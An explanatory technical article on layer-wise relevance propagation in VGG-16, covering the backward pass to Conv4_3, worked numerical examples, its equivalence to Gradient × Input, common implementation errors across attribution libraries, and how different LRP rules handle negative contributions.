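# Choosing a relevance method for red and blue evidence maps in VGG networks: LRP, deep Taylor and their alternatives

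## What a relevance map of a VGG network shows

A relevance map is a picture that marks which parts of an image raised a neural network's score for a class and which parts lowered it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example, a map of a basketball scene for the "basketball" score of the image classifier VGG-16. Red pixels add to the score and blue pixels take away from it. Chormai and colleagues then split the map into four parts, in which the red falls on the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball, respectively.

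So some of the "basketball" score comes from things other than a basketball. The amount and location of red and blue depend on both the network and the method that divides up the score, and the many such methods produce different maps.

### The network, and where Conv4_3 sits in it

VGG-16 is named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford and the network's sixteen layers with trainable weights. Thirteen of these layers are convolutions, arranged in five blocks, and three are dense layers. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced the network, along with shallower and deeper versions, in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1,000 numbers, one for each class in the ImageNet competition.

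In a convolution, each unit computes a weighted sum over a 3 by 3 patch of the layer below, across all its channels, and adds a constant called the bias. The layer applies each set of weights at every position in the grid, and the resulting grid of values is a channel. A ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero, and the result is the unit's activation. Each block ends in a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in every 2 by 2 square and so halves the width and height of the grid. The fifth pooling leaves 512 channels of 7 by 7 values. The dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit below, turn these into 4,096 values, then another 4,096, then the 1,000 class scores.

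Those raw scores are the logits. The softmax, the last step, converts them into probabilities that sum to one. Maps usually start from the logit because each probability depends on all 1,000 logits. For example, the probability of "basketball" can drop only because the logit of "volleyball" went up.

The table lists the five blocks in the order an image passes through them. "Region" is the width, in pixels, of the input square that can affect one unit in the block's last convolution. "Step" is the distance between the regions of two neighbouring units.

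| Block | Convolutions | Channels | Grid | Region | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 92 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 16 |

Conv4_3 is the third convolution of the fourth block, and Chormai and colleagues read its values after the ReLU. Three pooling layers come before it, each halving the height and width, so its grid is 224 / 8 = 28 units on a side. With 512 channels, the layer has 401,408 activations, more than twice the number of values in the image.

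The 92 pixels come from simple bookkeeping. A 3 by 3 convolution widens the region by two steps. A pooling widens it by one step and then doubles the step. Starting from a single pixel and a step of 1:

- Block 1: 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and pooling makes it 6.
- Block 2, step 2: 6 + 4 + 4 = 14, and pooling makes it 16.
- Block 3, step 4: 16 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 40, and pooling makes it 44.
- Block 4, step 8: 44 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 92.

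*Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) lists the same values layer by layer. They are upper limits, because a pixel at the edge of the square reaches the unit through far fewer paths than one in the middle and usually has little influence. *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) estimated the area that matters in practice from the image regions that activate a unit most strongly. Its estimate for Conv4_3 was about 54 pixels wide, which covers about 6% of the image's area, compared with about 17% for the full square.

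Chormai and colleagues examined what units with that reach respond to using NetDissect, a procedure that matches each channel to a labelled visual concept by measuring how well the two overlap. Counting only matches above the procedure's threshold, they found 51 distinct concepts at Conv4_3, including 22 textures, 15 object parts and 10 whole objects. At Conv5_3, one block later, they found 96 concepts, including 31 whole objects. Conv4_3 is therefore a middle layer in the concepts it detects as well as in its position. This makes it suitable for studying what a class score consists of, because jerseys and court markings are still represented separately there.

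### Relevance, evidence and counter-evidence

Attribution divides a network's output among its inputs. Each input gets a number for its contribution, here called its relevance. The division can stop at any layer before the pixels, so each of the 401,408 units of Conv4_3 can have its own share of the "basketball" logit. The map shows evidence for the class (positive relevance) in red and counter-evidence (negative relevance) in blue. Blue means only that a unit or pixel lowers this one logit; the map doesn't show which other class, if any, gains.

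Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, computes these shares by walking backward from the output. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, write the procedure as two equations. Let $R_k$ be the relevance of unit $k$ in some layer, and $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ the part of it that goes to unit $j$ in the layer below. Then

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}.$$

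The first equation requires each unit to pass all of its relevance to units in the layer below. The second sets a lower unit's relevance to the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. Together they give conservation, which means that the relevance in every layer sums to the logit. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current into each junction equals the current out of it, so the current entering the circuit equals the current leaving it.

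In real networks, biases also contribute to a unit's sum, and the relevance assigned to a bias can't be passed to a unit below. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, treat the biases as extra nodes with relevance of their own. On VGG-16, the relevance of the pixels and biases then adds up to the logit to within rounding error. But the propagation rules they tested assign different shares of the logit to the biases, so the pixels of two maps can add up to different amounts even when both methods conserve relevance.

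Because relevance is conserved, its sum over a region is meaningful. Montavon and colleagues cite a study that measured how much a classifier relied on context by summing relevance separately inside and outside the box around an object. Conservation fixes the difference between total red and total blue, but not the size of either, which depends on the rule for handling negative contributions. For example, with a hypothetical logit of 12 and biases ignored, a map could have 15 units of red and 3 of blue, or 112 of red and 100 of blue.

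Relevance also differs from sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of a car. Relevance concerns what makes the image a car, while sensitivity concerns what would make it more or less of one. Squared gradients, the classic sensitivity measure, add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to the score. Gibaru and Nyiri similarly note that LRP divides up an output but does not predict how the output would respond to a disturbance. Deleting a pixel with a relevance of 0.3 does not necessarily lower the logit by 0.3. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that, under some rules, an input with no effect on the output can still receive relevance.

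A relevance map explains the model's score, not the object in the photograph. For example, VGG-16 relies partly on watermarks in Chinese characters when it predicts "carton", because they appear in training photographs of that class. Chormai and colleagues checked this by pasting watermarks onto a quarter of the test images from four classes that VGG-16 tends to confuse with cartons: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Accuracy over the five classes fell from about 82% to 76%. A map that colors the watermark red is therefore correct. It would be a mistake to read it as a statement about cartons, and a worse one to prefer another map because its red stays on the box. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same distinction for physical systems, recommending LRP for auditing which variables a model relies on, but not for diagnosing the instability of the system itself.

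### The backend and the choices behind a map

Chormai and colleagues label some of their pictures as made with "the LRP backend". A backend is the attribution method together with its settings. Their method for splitting a map into components can run on top of several attribution methods. Besides LRP, these are Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the local slope of the score; Integrated Gradients, which averages such slopes along a path from a blank image; and the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others.

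LRP can use different rules in different layers, an assignment called a composite, so the name "LRP" alone does not fully specify the method. For VGG-16, Chormai and colleagues used LRP-gamma, a rule whose parameter gamma gives extra weight to positive contributions. They set gamma to 0.5 in the first two blocks, 0.25 in the third, 0.1 in the fourth, and zero in the fifth block and the dense layers. Running LRP with one rule throughout will produce a different map from the same network and photograph.

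Anyone who makes a red and blue map takes five decisions, whether knowingly or by accepting the defaults of a software library:

1. Which score to explain. It is usually the logit of the predicted class, but any of the 1,000 will do, and a map for the runner-up class is often worth having.
2. Which rule to apply in each layer. This has the largest say in how much blue survives.
3. Which layer to inspect. At Conv4_3 the result is a block of 512 × 28 × 28 signed numbers, which still needs condensing before anyone can look at it.
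4. How to get from that layer to the pixels. One can continue the propagation down to the image, or simply enlarge the 28 by 28 grid, which gives a much blurrier picture.
5. How to turn numbers into colours. The scale determines whether weak counter-evidence shows up as pale blue or vanishes into white.

Published maps often omit this information. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists sensitivity to the choice of rule among the weaknesses of LRP and recommends that authors report the rules and parameters. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* goes further, recommending that they justify the rule they chose for each layer. This is reasonable because the two maps with the invented logit of 12 would give a reader quite different impressions of how contested the decision was.

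### How the methods developed, and why they still meet on VGG-16

The idea of propagating a prediction backward is slightly older than LRP. Landecker and colleagues used it on hierarchical networks in 2013. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, for deep convolutional classifiers among other models. Montavon and colleagues circulated deep Taylor decomposition the same year and published it in a journal in 2017. Their method derives propagation rules from a first-order Taylor expansion at each neuron, which gave some of the rules a mathematical justification they had lacked.

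Researchers then moved from looking for one good rule to combining several. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) treated the choice of rule at each layer as a topic of its own, and these combinations, called composites, soon became common practice. In 2022, Chormai and colleagues instead kept an existing backend and looked inside Conv4_3 for groups of activation patterns that carry separate parts of the evidence. The court, outfits, faces and ball come from these groups.

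Much of this work has used VGG-16, which is no longer a good classifier. Chormai and colleagues give its accuracy on ImageNet as 72%, against 82% for NFNet-F0, the smallest model in its family. New papers still use VGG-16, however. *How Does a Deep Neural Network Look at Lexical Stress* (2025) trained one to identify the stressed syllable of an English word from a spectrogram, and applied a composite of LRP rules to see which parts of the sound mattered. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, traced relevance through several VGG-16 layers at once. Gibaru and Nyiri compared propagation rules on it in November 2026.

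Habit and the desire for comparable results probably explain part of this. The better reason is that VGG-16 is a plain chain of layers, and the theory applies most cleanly to such networks. Xiong and colleagues state their framework for networks without skip connections, so other networks must first be rewritten into that form. Skip connections are shortcuts that carry values past a layer in later architectures. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which tested VGG-16 alongside the more recent ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, proves its exact results about LRP for ReLU networks. In a transformer, the normalisation layers and attention weights depend on the input, which breaks conservation unless they are held fixed during the backward pass.

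ReLU also makes every hidden activation in VGG-16 zero or positive, so the sign of a contribution between hidden layers is the sign of the weight. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network that Gibaru and Nyiri also tested, has hidden values of both signs. The z-plus rule conserves the output on VGG-16 but loses part of it on ConvNeXt-Tiny. A backend that works well on VGG-16 therefore needs to be checked again before anyone relies on it for a newer model.

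## Carrying the class score back to Conv4_3

Computing relevance at Conv4_3 takes one forward pass through the whole network and a backward pass through the layers above Conv4_3: the three dense layers, the fifth pooling layer, the three convolutions of block 5 and the fourth pooling layer. The rules for the layers below Conv4_3 are needed only to carry relevance from there to the pixels.

### The backward pass, layer by layer

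The forward pass classifies the image as usual, but the program stores every layer's activations because a unit's share of the relevance in the backward pass depends on how active it was. In *Tutorial*, Montavon (2016) gives code for VGG-16 and runs it on a photograph of a castle. The network gives "castle" a logit of 11.029, ahead of "church" at 9.522 and "monastery" at 9.401.

The starting relevance is then 11.029 for the "castle" output and zero for the other 999 outputs. Samek, Arras and colleagues also start from the score before the softmax in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They add that when the network picks the wrong class, it may be more useful to start from the correct class and see what in the image supported it.

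From there the relevance moves down in eight steps:

| Passing down through | Relevance arrives at | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Third dense layer | Second dense layer's activations | 4,096 |
| Second dense layer | First dense layer's activations | 4,096 |
| First dense layer | Output of the fifth pooling | 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 |
| Fifth pooling | Conv5_3 | 512 × 14 × 14 = 100,352 |
| Conv5_3 | Conv5_2 | 100,352 |
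| Conv5_2 | Conv5_1 | 100,352 |
| Conv5_1 | Output of the fourth pooling | 100,352 |
| Fourth pooling | Conv4_3 | 512 × 28 × 28 = 401,408 |

The ReLUs need no row of their own. Each has one input and one output, so relevance passes through unchanged.

Dense layers and convolutions share one formula, because a convolution is a dense layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. Montavon writes it as

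$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}{\epsilon + \sum_{0,j} a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})}\,R_k .$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to unit $k$ above it, and $R_k$ is the relevance that unit $k$ already has. The sum in the denominator runs over all the lower units and the bias, which counts as unit 0 with a constant activation of 1.

The propagation rules differ in $\rho$ and $\epsilon$. The function $\rho$ can change the weights, for instance by enlarging the positive ones, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. LRP-0, the simplest rule, leaves the weights unchanged and sets $\epsilon$ to zero. Each lower unit then receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the sum above it.

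Montavon breaks the formula into four steps, which the program repeats at every layer:

1. Forward: $z_k = \epsilon + \sum_{0,j} a_j\,\rho(w_{jk})$, the upper unit's sum with the modified weights.
2. Divide: $s_k = R_k / z_k$.
3. Backward: $c_j = \sum_k \rho(w_{jk})\,s_k$.
4. Multiply: $R_j = a_j c_j$.

Step 3 sends numbers backward through the weights, which deep-learning libraries already do when they compute gradients. Montavon therefore uses PyTorch to compute the gradient of $\sum_k z_k s_k$ with respect to the lower activations, treating each $s_k$ as a constant. This avoids writing backward code for convolutions. LXT, a library that applies LRP to transformers, uses the same shortcut, which according to its documentation is correct only for linear operations. The rules also add only modest computation, which Chormai and colleagues found to be less than ten times the original amount.

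Max-pooling isn't linear and has no weights, so it needs a convention for passing relevance back. The common convention, winner-take-all, gives all the relevance to the largest of the four values in a square. Montavon instead treats the pooling as an average during the backward pass, so the four values share the relevance in proportion to their activations. For a square with activations 4, 1, 1 and 0 and a relevance of 6, winner-take-all gives (6, 0, 0, 0) and averaging gives (4, 1, 1, 0).

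The fourth pooling layer divides the 401,408 relevance values at Conv4_3 into 100,352 two-by-two squares. Winner-take-all assigns relevance to only one position in each square, so at least three quarters of the values are exactly zero. The 28 by 28 map looks less sparse because it combines channels whose winners are in different corners of the square.

LRP-0 also assigns the fraction $b_k/z_k$ of each unit's relevance to its bias $b_k$. The total relevance at Conv4_3 therefore differs from the logit by the amount assigned to biases in the six layers above. Because biases can be negative, the total can exceed the logit.

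### A worked example

Let three units of an inner layer have activations (2, 1, 1). Two hidden units sit above them, with no biases:

- The first has weights (1, −1, 0.5), so its value is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
- The second has weights (−0.5, 2, 1), so its value is −1 + 2 + 1 = 2.

Both values are positive, so the ReLU does not change them. The logit is twice the first value minus the second, which is 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1.

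With LRP-0, the logit of 1 splits into its two terms, and the hidden units get relevance (3, −2). Step 2 divides these by the hidden values, giving 3/1.5 = 2 and −2/2 = −1. Step 3 sends the results back through the weights:

$$c_1 = 1\cdot 2 + (-0.5)(-1) = 2.5,\quad c_2 = -1\cdot 2 + 2\,(-1) = -4,\quad c_3 = 0.5\cdot 2 + 1\,(-1) = 0.$$

Multiplying by the activations gives an input relevance of (5, −4, 0), which adds up to the logit.

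The first unit's relevance of 5 is the sum of 4 for raising the first hidden unit and 1 for suppressing the second. The second hidden unit lowers the class score, so suppressing it counts as evidence for the class. The third unit is active and feeds both hidden units, but its contributions of +1 and −1 cancel.

The z-plus rule shares relevance only among positive contributions. At the top, only the first hidden unit contributes positively, so the hidden relevance is (1, 0). The positive contributions to that unit are 2 from the first input and 0.5 from the third, so the input relevance is (0.8, 0, 0.2).

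The two results for the same network both add up to 1, but they are quite different. The second unit goes from strong counter-evidence to nothing, while the third goes from nothing to mild evidence. No negative value remains, so a picture of this result would have no blue on any colour scale.

Adding a bias of 0.5 to the first hidden unit raises both its value and the logit to 2. Under LRP-0, the hidden relevance is then (4, −2). The three inputs still get (5, −4, 0), and the remaining 1 goes to the bias.

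### The tensor at Conv4_3 and the context vector

In VGG-16, the same arithmetic gives 512 × 28 × 28 signed numbers, one for each unit of Conv4_3. Summing over the 512 channels leaves a 28 × 28 map of where in the image the evidence lies, which is how Montavon draws the inner layers. Summing over the 784 positions instead leaves one score per channel. These scores show what kind of feature the evidence comes from, if we know what each channel responds to.

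Both sums have the same total, and in both, positive and negative relevance can cancel. If one channel has a relevance of 10 at some position and another has −9.5, the map shows a pale 0.5 there.

Relevance mixes two things: how active a unit is, and how much the network credits each unit of its activation. Chormai and colleagues separate them with the context vector, whose entries are

$$c_j = \frac{R_j}{a_j}.$$

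They set the entry to zero for units with zero activation. For active units, the entries are the $c_j$ from step 3, so a program that follows the four steps has already computed them. At each position, Conv4_3 has 512 activations and a context vector of 512 entries. Their method for splitting a map into components takes these pairs as input.

In the example, the context vector under LRP-0 is (2.5, −4, 0). Chormai and colleagues interpret such a vector as the model's response to a small change in the activations, and that interpretation is exactly right here. Raising the first activation from 2 to 2.1 raises the logit from 1 to 1.25, which is 2.5 per unit of activation.

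The interpretation is less exact under other rules. The z-plus rule gives a context vector of (0.4, 0, 0.2), even though the logit depends on the three activations in the same way as before.

Even under LRP-0, it only covers small changes. Setting the first activation to zero pushes the first hidden unit below zero, where the ReLU cuts it off. The logit therefore falls by 4, from 1 to −3, rather than by the 5 that the unit's relevance might suggest.

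### Why relevance at Conv4_3 equals activation times gradient

The LRP-0 context vector in the example is also the gradient of the logit, and this doesn't depend on the particular numbers chosen. This matters for the VGG-16 settings of Chormai and colleagues because they use LRP-0 in every layer with weights above Conv4_3. Their gamma is zero in the dense layers and in block 5, and LRP-gamma with a gamma of zero is LRP-0.

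Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation $a_k$, and suppose that $R_k = a_k g_k$ throughout some layer. This is true at the top, where the relevance is the logit itself and its gradient is 1. The argument then goes down one layer at a time:

- If unit $k$ is active, its activation equals its sum $z_k$, so step 2 gives $s_k = g_k$. If it is inactive, it has no relevance and $s_k$ is zero.
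- Step 3 therefore adds up $w_{jk}g_k$ over the active units, which is how the chain rule obtains the gradient $g_j$. Step 4 gives $R_j = a_j g_j$.
- At a winner-take-all pooling, the winner has the same activation as the pooled value and receives the whole gradient. The other three units receive no gradient and no relevance.

Biases don't disturb the argument, because $z_k$ already includes them. The relevance of each Conv4_3 unit is thus its activation times the gradient of the logit, which is what Gradient × Input gives at the same layer. With torchvision's VGG-16, an image tensor `x` and a class index `t`, it takes a few lines and no LRP library:

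```python
model = torchvision.models.vgg16(weights="DEFAULT").eval()
a = model.features[:23](x).detach().requires_grad_(True)
h = model.avgpool(model.features[23:](a)).flatten(1)
logit = model.classifier(h)[0, t]
g, = torch.autograd.grad(logit, a)
R = (a * g).detach()   # 1 x 512 x 28 x 28
```

This result follows from the gamma values that Chormai and colleagues list and from winner-take-all pooling, which they describe as typical. It has not been checked against their code, so anyone who reuses that code should compare its Conv4_3 relevance with `R` before relying on the equality.

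If it holds, their positive gammas act only between Conv4_3 and the pixels, so changing them does not affect the 28 by 28 map. Enlarging that map instead of propagating further in effect produces a Gradient × Input map, even if it is labelled LRP. Any difference between the pixel maps of LRP and Gradient × Input arises in the ten convolutions and three poolings from Conv4_3 down.

Samek and colleagues warn that LRP-0 follows the gradient closely and becomes noisy in deep networks, and they would reserve it for simple functions such as the very top layers. Here LRP-0 covers six layers with weights, and any noise they add is already in the Conv4_3 tensor before a positive gamma takes effect.

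The equality holds for relevance but not always for the context vectors. Although an inactive unit has zero relevance, its gradient may well be non-zero, since the score could change if the unit became active. Chormai and colleagues set the LRP entry for such a unit to zero but use the gradient itself for Gradient × Input, so the two vectors agree only at active units. The difference disappears in the relevance map, but it can affect their component analysis, which multiplies one channel's context entry by another channel's activation. Reproducing the LRP context vectors from gradients requires setting the gradient to zero wherever the activation is zero.

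With other LRP settings, the relevance at Conv4_3 no longer equals activation times gradient, even though the network is the same and the method is still called LRP. Montavon, for example, averages over the pooling squares and uses a large epsilon in blocks 4 and 5, equal to a quarter of the root mean square of each layer's sums.

### Errors in practice

A common mistake is to explain the probability instead of the logit. The gradient of the probability $p_t$ of class $t$ is

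$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial a_j} = p_t\Big(g_{tj} - \sum_k p_k\,g_{kj}\Big),$$

where $g_{kj}$ is the gradient of logit $k$ with respect to activation $a_j$. The term in brackets compares the class with a weighted average of all 1,000 classes. In the castle photograph, the ten highest logits already imply that "castle" has a probability of at most 59%, and "church" of at most 13%. Walls and towers that support both classes would partly cancel out of the map. When the network is nearly certain, the bracket approaches zero and the whole map fades. A deliberate comparison between classes can be useful, but this one happens by accident and changes with the network's confidence.

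Torchvision's VGG models end in a linear layer, so they return logits. The Keras version ends in a softmax by default, and iNNvestigate, an attribution library for Keras, has a function that removes it. ExplainabilityMethods, a Julia library, checks a model for an output softmax before running LRP.

A different error arises when Conv4_3 is read before its ReLU but the gradient is taken after it. Suppose a unit's sum is −3, so its activation is 0, and the gradient just after the ReLU is −2. Multiplying the sum by that gradient gives +6, which is strong evidence from a unit that passed nothing to the next layer. Taking both values from before the ReLU avoids this, because the gradient there is zero and so is the product.

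In torchvision's VGG-16, Conv4_3 is module 21 of `features` and its ReLU is module 22. The variant with batch normalisation has more modules, so its module 22 is the ReLU after Conv3_3, and the ReLU after Conv4_3 is module 32. Checking the tensor's shape can reveal that it comes from the wrong block, but can't show whether it was taken before or after the ReLU, because the shape is the same.

In-place ReLUs make this harder to notice. *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet*, a tutorial for the PyTorch LRP library Zennit, prints the layers of a torchvision VGG, and every ReLU has `inplace=True`. Such a ReLU overwrites its input with its output, so a script that keeps a reference to the convolution's output will end up with the values from after the ReLU unless it copies the output immediately. PyTorch can also stop with an error when an in-place ReLU overwrites a tensor that a backward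 hook is tracking. Setting `inplace=False` in every ReLU solves both problems.

The VGG-BN variants apply batch normalisation between each convolution and its ReLU, rescaling and shifting every channel by constants learned in training. Samek and colleagues merge these constants into the convolution's weights and bias before applying LRP. Without this step, red and blue can be swapped in the evidence map. For example, if a unit receives contributions of 3 and −4 and the normalisation adds 2, its final value is 1. If the unit's relevance is also 1, LRP-0 on the merged layer assigns 3 and −4 to the inputs and 2 to the bias. If relevance instead passes through the normalisation unchanged, the program divides by the convolution's own sum of −1, and the inputs get −3 and 4.

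Zennit's `VGGCanonizer` merges batch normalisation into the convolutions. According to its tutorial, such a step is necessary for LRP to work properly on VGG-BN. The tutorial also demonstrates a composite that deliberately ignores the normalisation, which is easy to copy by mistake. According to Zennit's *Getting started*, the merging works only if the model registers its layers in the order it uses them. Julia-XAI's *API Reference* lists a `canonize` function for this.

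Libraries also use different initial relevance values. Captum's *LRP* documentation uses the model's output score, so the "castle" map would start from 11.029. Zennit's tutorial uses a vector with a 1 for the chosen class, so the total starts at 1. Normalising each map separately hides the difference if the logit is positive.

If the logit is negative, starting from 1 reverses the colours. Suppose a second class in the small network above has output weights (−2, 1), so its logit is −1. The first hidden unit lowers that logit by 3. Starting from the logit gives the hidden units relevances of (−3, 2), which have the right signs, but starting from 1 gives (3, −2). Multiplying the finished map by the logit corrects the scale and the signs, because every relevance value is proportional to the starting value.

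The defaults for the rules differ as well:

- Captum uses an epsilon rule for supported layers to which the user has assigned no rule.
- Zennit's gamma rule has a default gamma of 0.25. Its ready-made EpsilonGammaBox composite uses a single gamma for all convolutions after the first, including block 5, so its Conv4_3 relevance is not activation times gradient.
- Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* gives a default epsilon of 0.000001, which is close to LRP-0. Montavon's epsilon grows with the layer's values and absorbs a noticeable part of the relevance.
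- Zennit's example command for VGG-16 includes the option `--no-bias`, which leaves biases out when dividing up relevance. In the example with a bias of 0.5, the inputs would then get about (6.33, −4.67, 0.33) instead of (5, −4, 0).

Checking one sum catches many of these mistakes in the LRP-0 layers above Conv4_3. The total relevance at Conv4_3, plus the sum of each bias in the six layers above times the gradient of the logit with respect to that bias, should equal the logit to within rounding error. In the small example with a bias, the bias product is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the inputs add another 1, and the logit is 2.

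## The LRP rules and how each treats negative contributions

The LRP rules differ mainly in how they handle contributions that lower a neuron's sum. This determines how much blue appears in the map and strongly affects how noisy the map looks.

Let $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ be the contribution of unit $j$ to neuron $k$, and let $z_k$ be the sum of all contributions to that neuron, counting the bias as one of them. Let $P_k$ be the sum of the positive contributions and $N_k$ the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones, so that $z_k = P_k - N_k$. A ReLU neuron is active only when $P_k$ is larger than $N_k$.

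### The rules for hidden layers

The example is a neuron with contributions of 2, −1 and 0.5, like the first hidden unit of the small network in the previous section. It has no bias and a relevance of 1.5. Its contributions sum to 1.5, with a positive total of 2.5 and a negative total of 1 in magnitude.

LRP-0 follows the network's own arithmetic and shares the relevance in proportion to the contributions:

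$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k .$$

LRP-epsilon enlarges the denominator slightly, to avoid division by zero and to quieten weakly active neurons:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k .$$

The sign matters only for negative sums, which in VGG-16 means negative logits, because any other neuron with a negative sum is inactive. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses an epsilon of 0.001, which changes very little. A large epsilon has a large but uneven effect. At 0.5, it absorbs 83% of a neuron's relevance when the sum is 0.1, 25% in the example, and 5% when the sum is 10.

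LRP-gamma favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. With $z^+ = \max(0, z)$,

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk} + \gamma z_{jk}^+}{\sum_i \left(z_{ik} + \gamma z_{ik}^+\right)}\,R_k .$$

LRP-alpha-beta divides the relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, then combines the results:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{jk}^+}{P_k} - \beta\,\frac{|z_{jk}^-|}{N_k}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,\quad \beta \ge 0 .$$

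Here $z^- = \min(0, z)$. Montavon and colleagues call the negative part "counter-relevance". Setting alpha to 1 and beta to 0 leaves the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions altogether:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}^+}{P_k}\,R_k .$$

The table applies each rule to the example. The last column gives the negative relevance the neuron passes down per unit of its own relevance.

| Rule | Contribution 2 | Contribution −1 | Contribution 0.5 | Total | Blue per unit |
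|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.50 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | 1.76 | −0.71 | 0.44 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| LRP-alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2.4 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1 |
| z-plus | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0 |

LRP-epsilon shrinks red and blue by the same factor, so within one neuron it weakens the colours without changing their balance. LRP-gamma changes the balance, moving from LRP-0 at gamma = 0 towards z-plus as gamma grows. A gamma of 1 gives (1.5, −0.375, 0.375), a gamma of 10 gives about (1.25, −0.06, 0.31), and the limit is the z-plus result, (1.2, 0, 0.3).

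The formulas behind the last column show that gamma limits how much blue a neuron can pass down. Under LRP-0, the blue per unit of relevance is $N_k/(P_k - N_k)$, which grows without limit as $N_k$ approaches $P_k$. Under LRP-gamma it is $N_k/((1+\gamma)P_k - N_k)$, which stays below $1/\gamma$ for any active neuron. With a gamma of 0.25, a neuron with a relevance of 1 therefore passes down less than 4 units of blue, even when its activation is close to zero.

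LRP-alpha-beta fixes the share of negative (blue) relevance at beta, however strong the inhibition is. If the negative contribution in the example were −0.01 instead of −1, LRP-0 would give that input a relevance of about −0.006, but LRP-alpha-beta with alpha 2 and beta 1 would still give it −1.5. A strong blue patch under this rule may therefore come from very weak inhibition.

Setting alpha to 2 and beta to 1 triples the total of red and blue at each neuron that has contributions of both signs, since every unit of relevance becomes 2 of red and 1 of blue. Some of this cancels where the paths meet again, but the growth can compound with depth. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, Gibaru and Nyiri found that red and blue together came to 21 times the output in the median image. This fits an older observation reported by Montavon and colleagues that alpha 2 and beta 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while alpha 1 and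 beta 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends alpha 2 and beta 1 on appearance alone, for its "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps".

Papers use different sign conventions for beta. Many write $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the setting above becomes alpha 2 and beta −1. Under this convention, a positive beta gives inhibiting inputs positive relevance. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tested alpha 0.5 and beta 0.5. In the example, that gives (0.6, 0.75, 0.15), so the input that inhibited the neuron gets the most red. Gibaru and Nyiri later proposed weights that vary with each neuron's activity. With these weights, weakly active neurons send most of their relevance to inhibiting inputs, also with a positive sign. Red in such a map therefore shows that an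 input was involved, whether it supported or inhibited the neuron.

The names of the rules vary too. LRP-0 is also called the z-rule or LRP-z, and z-plus is also called LRP-α1β0 or Excitation Backpropagation. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses the name "ε-stabilized rule" for z-plus with a tiny epsilon, so it is safer to check a rule's formula than to rely on its name.

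### When the relevance adds up

A rule conserves relevance if the shares each neuron passes down, bias included, sum to one. Xiong and colleagues build their framework on this condition. They start with a table of unnormalised shares for each layer, require each neuron's shares to have a positive sum, and divide by that sum. They also scale the starting relevance to a total of one. Total relevance is then the same in every layer, so a unit of Conv4_3 can be compared with a unit of Conv5_3.

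LRP-0, LRP-gamma and z-plus satisfy the conservation condition by construction, provided that their denominators are not zero. LRP-epsilon does not satisfy it. In the example, its shares add up to 0.75, so a relevance of 0.375 is lost. Dividing by 0.75 would restore conservation, but it would also turn the rule back into LRP-0, because LRP-epsilon damps relevance only by losing some of it. Multiplying the finished map by a constant would not repair it either, because weak neurons lose a larger fraction of their relevance than strong ones.

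LRP-alpha-beta conserves relevance only at neurons with both positive and negative contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri say this assumption is left implicit in the literature. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction in the formula is 0/0. Programs usually drop that fraction, so the neuron passes on alpha times its relevance. In one of Gibaru and Nyiri's examples, a neuron with contributions of 2, 1 and 1 has a relevance of 12. With alpha 2 and beta 1, it passes on 24, and the relevance of the inputs adds up to 18 when the output is only 6. They fix this by using z-plus at such neurons, which gives 6, 3 and 3 and restores the total of 6.

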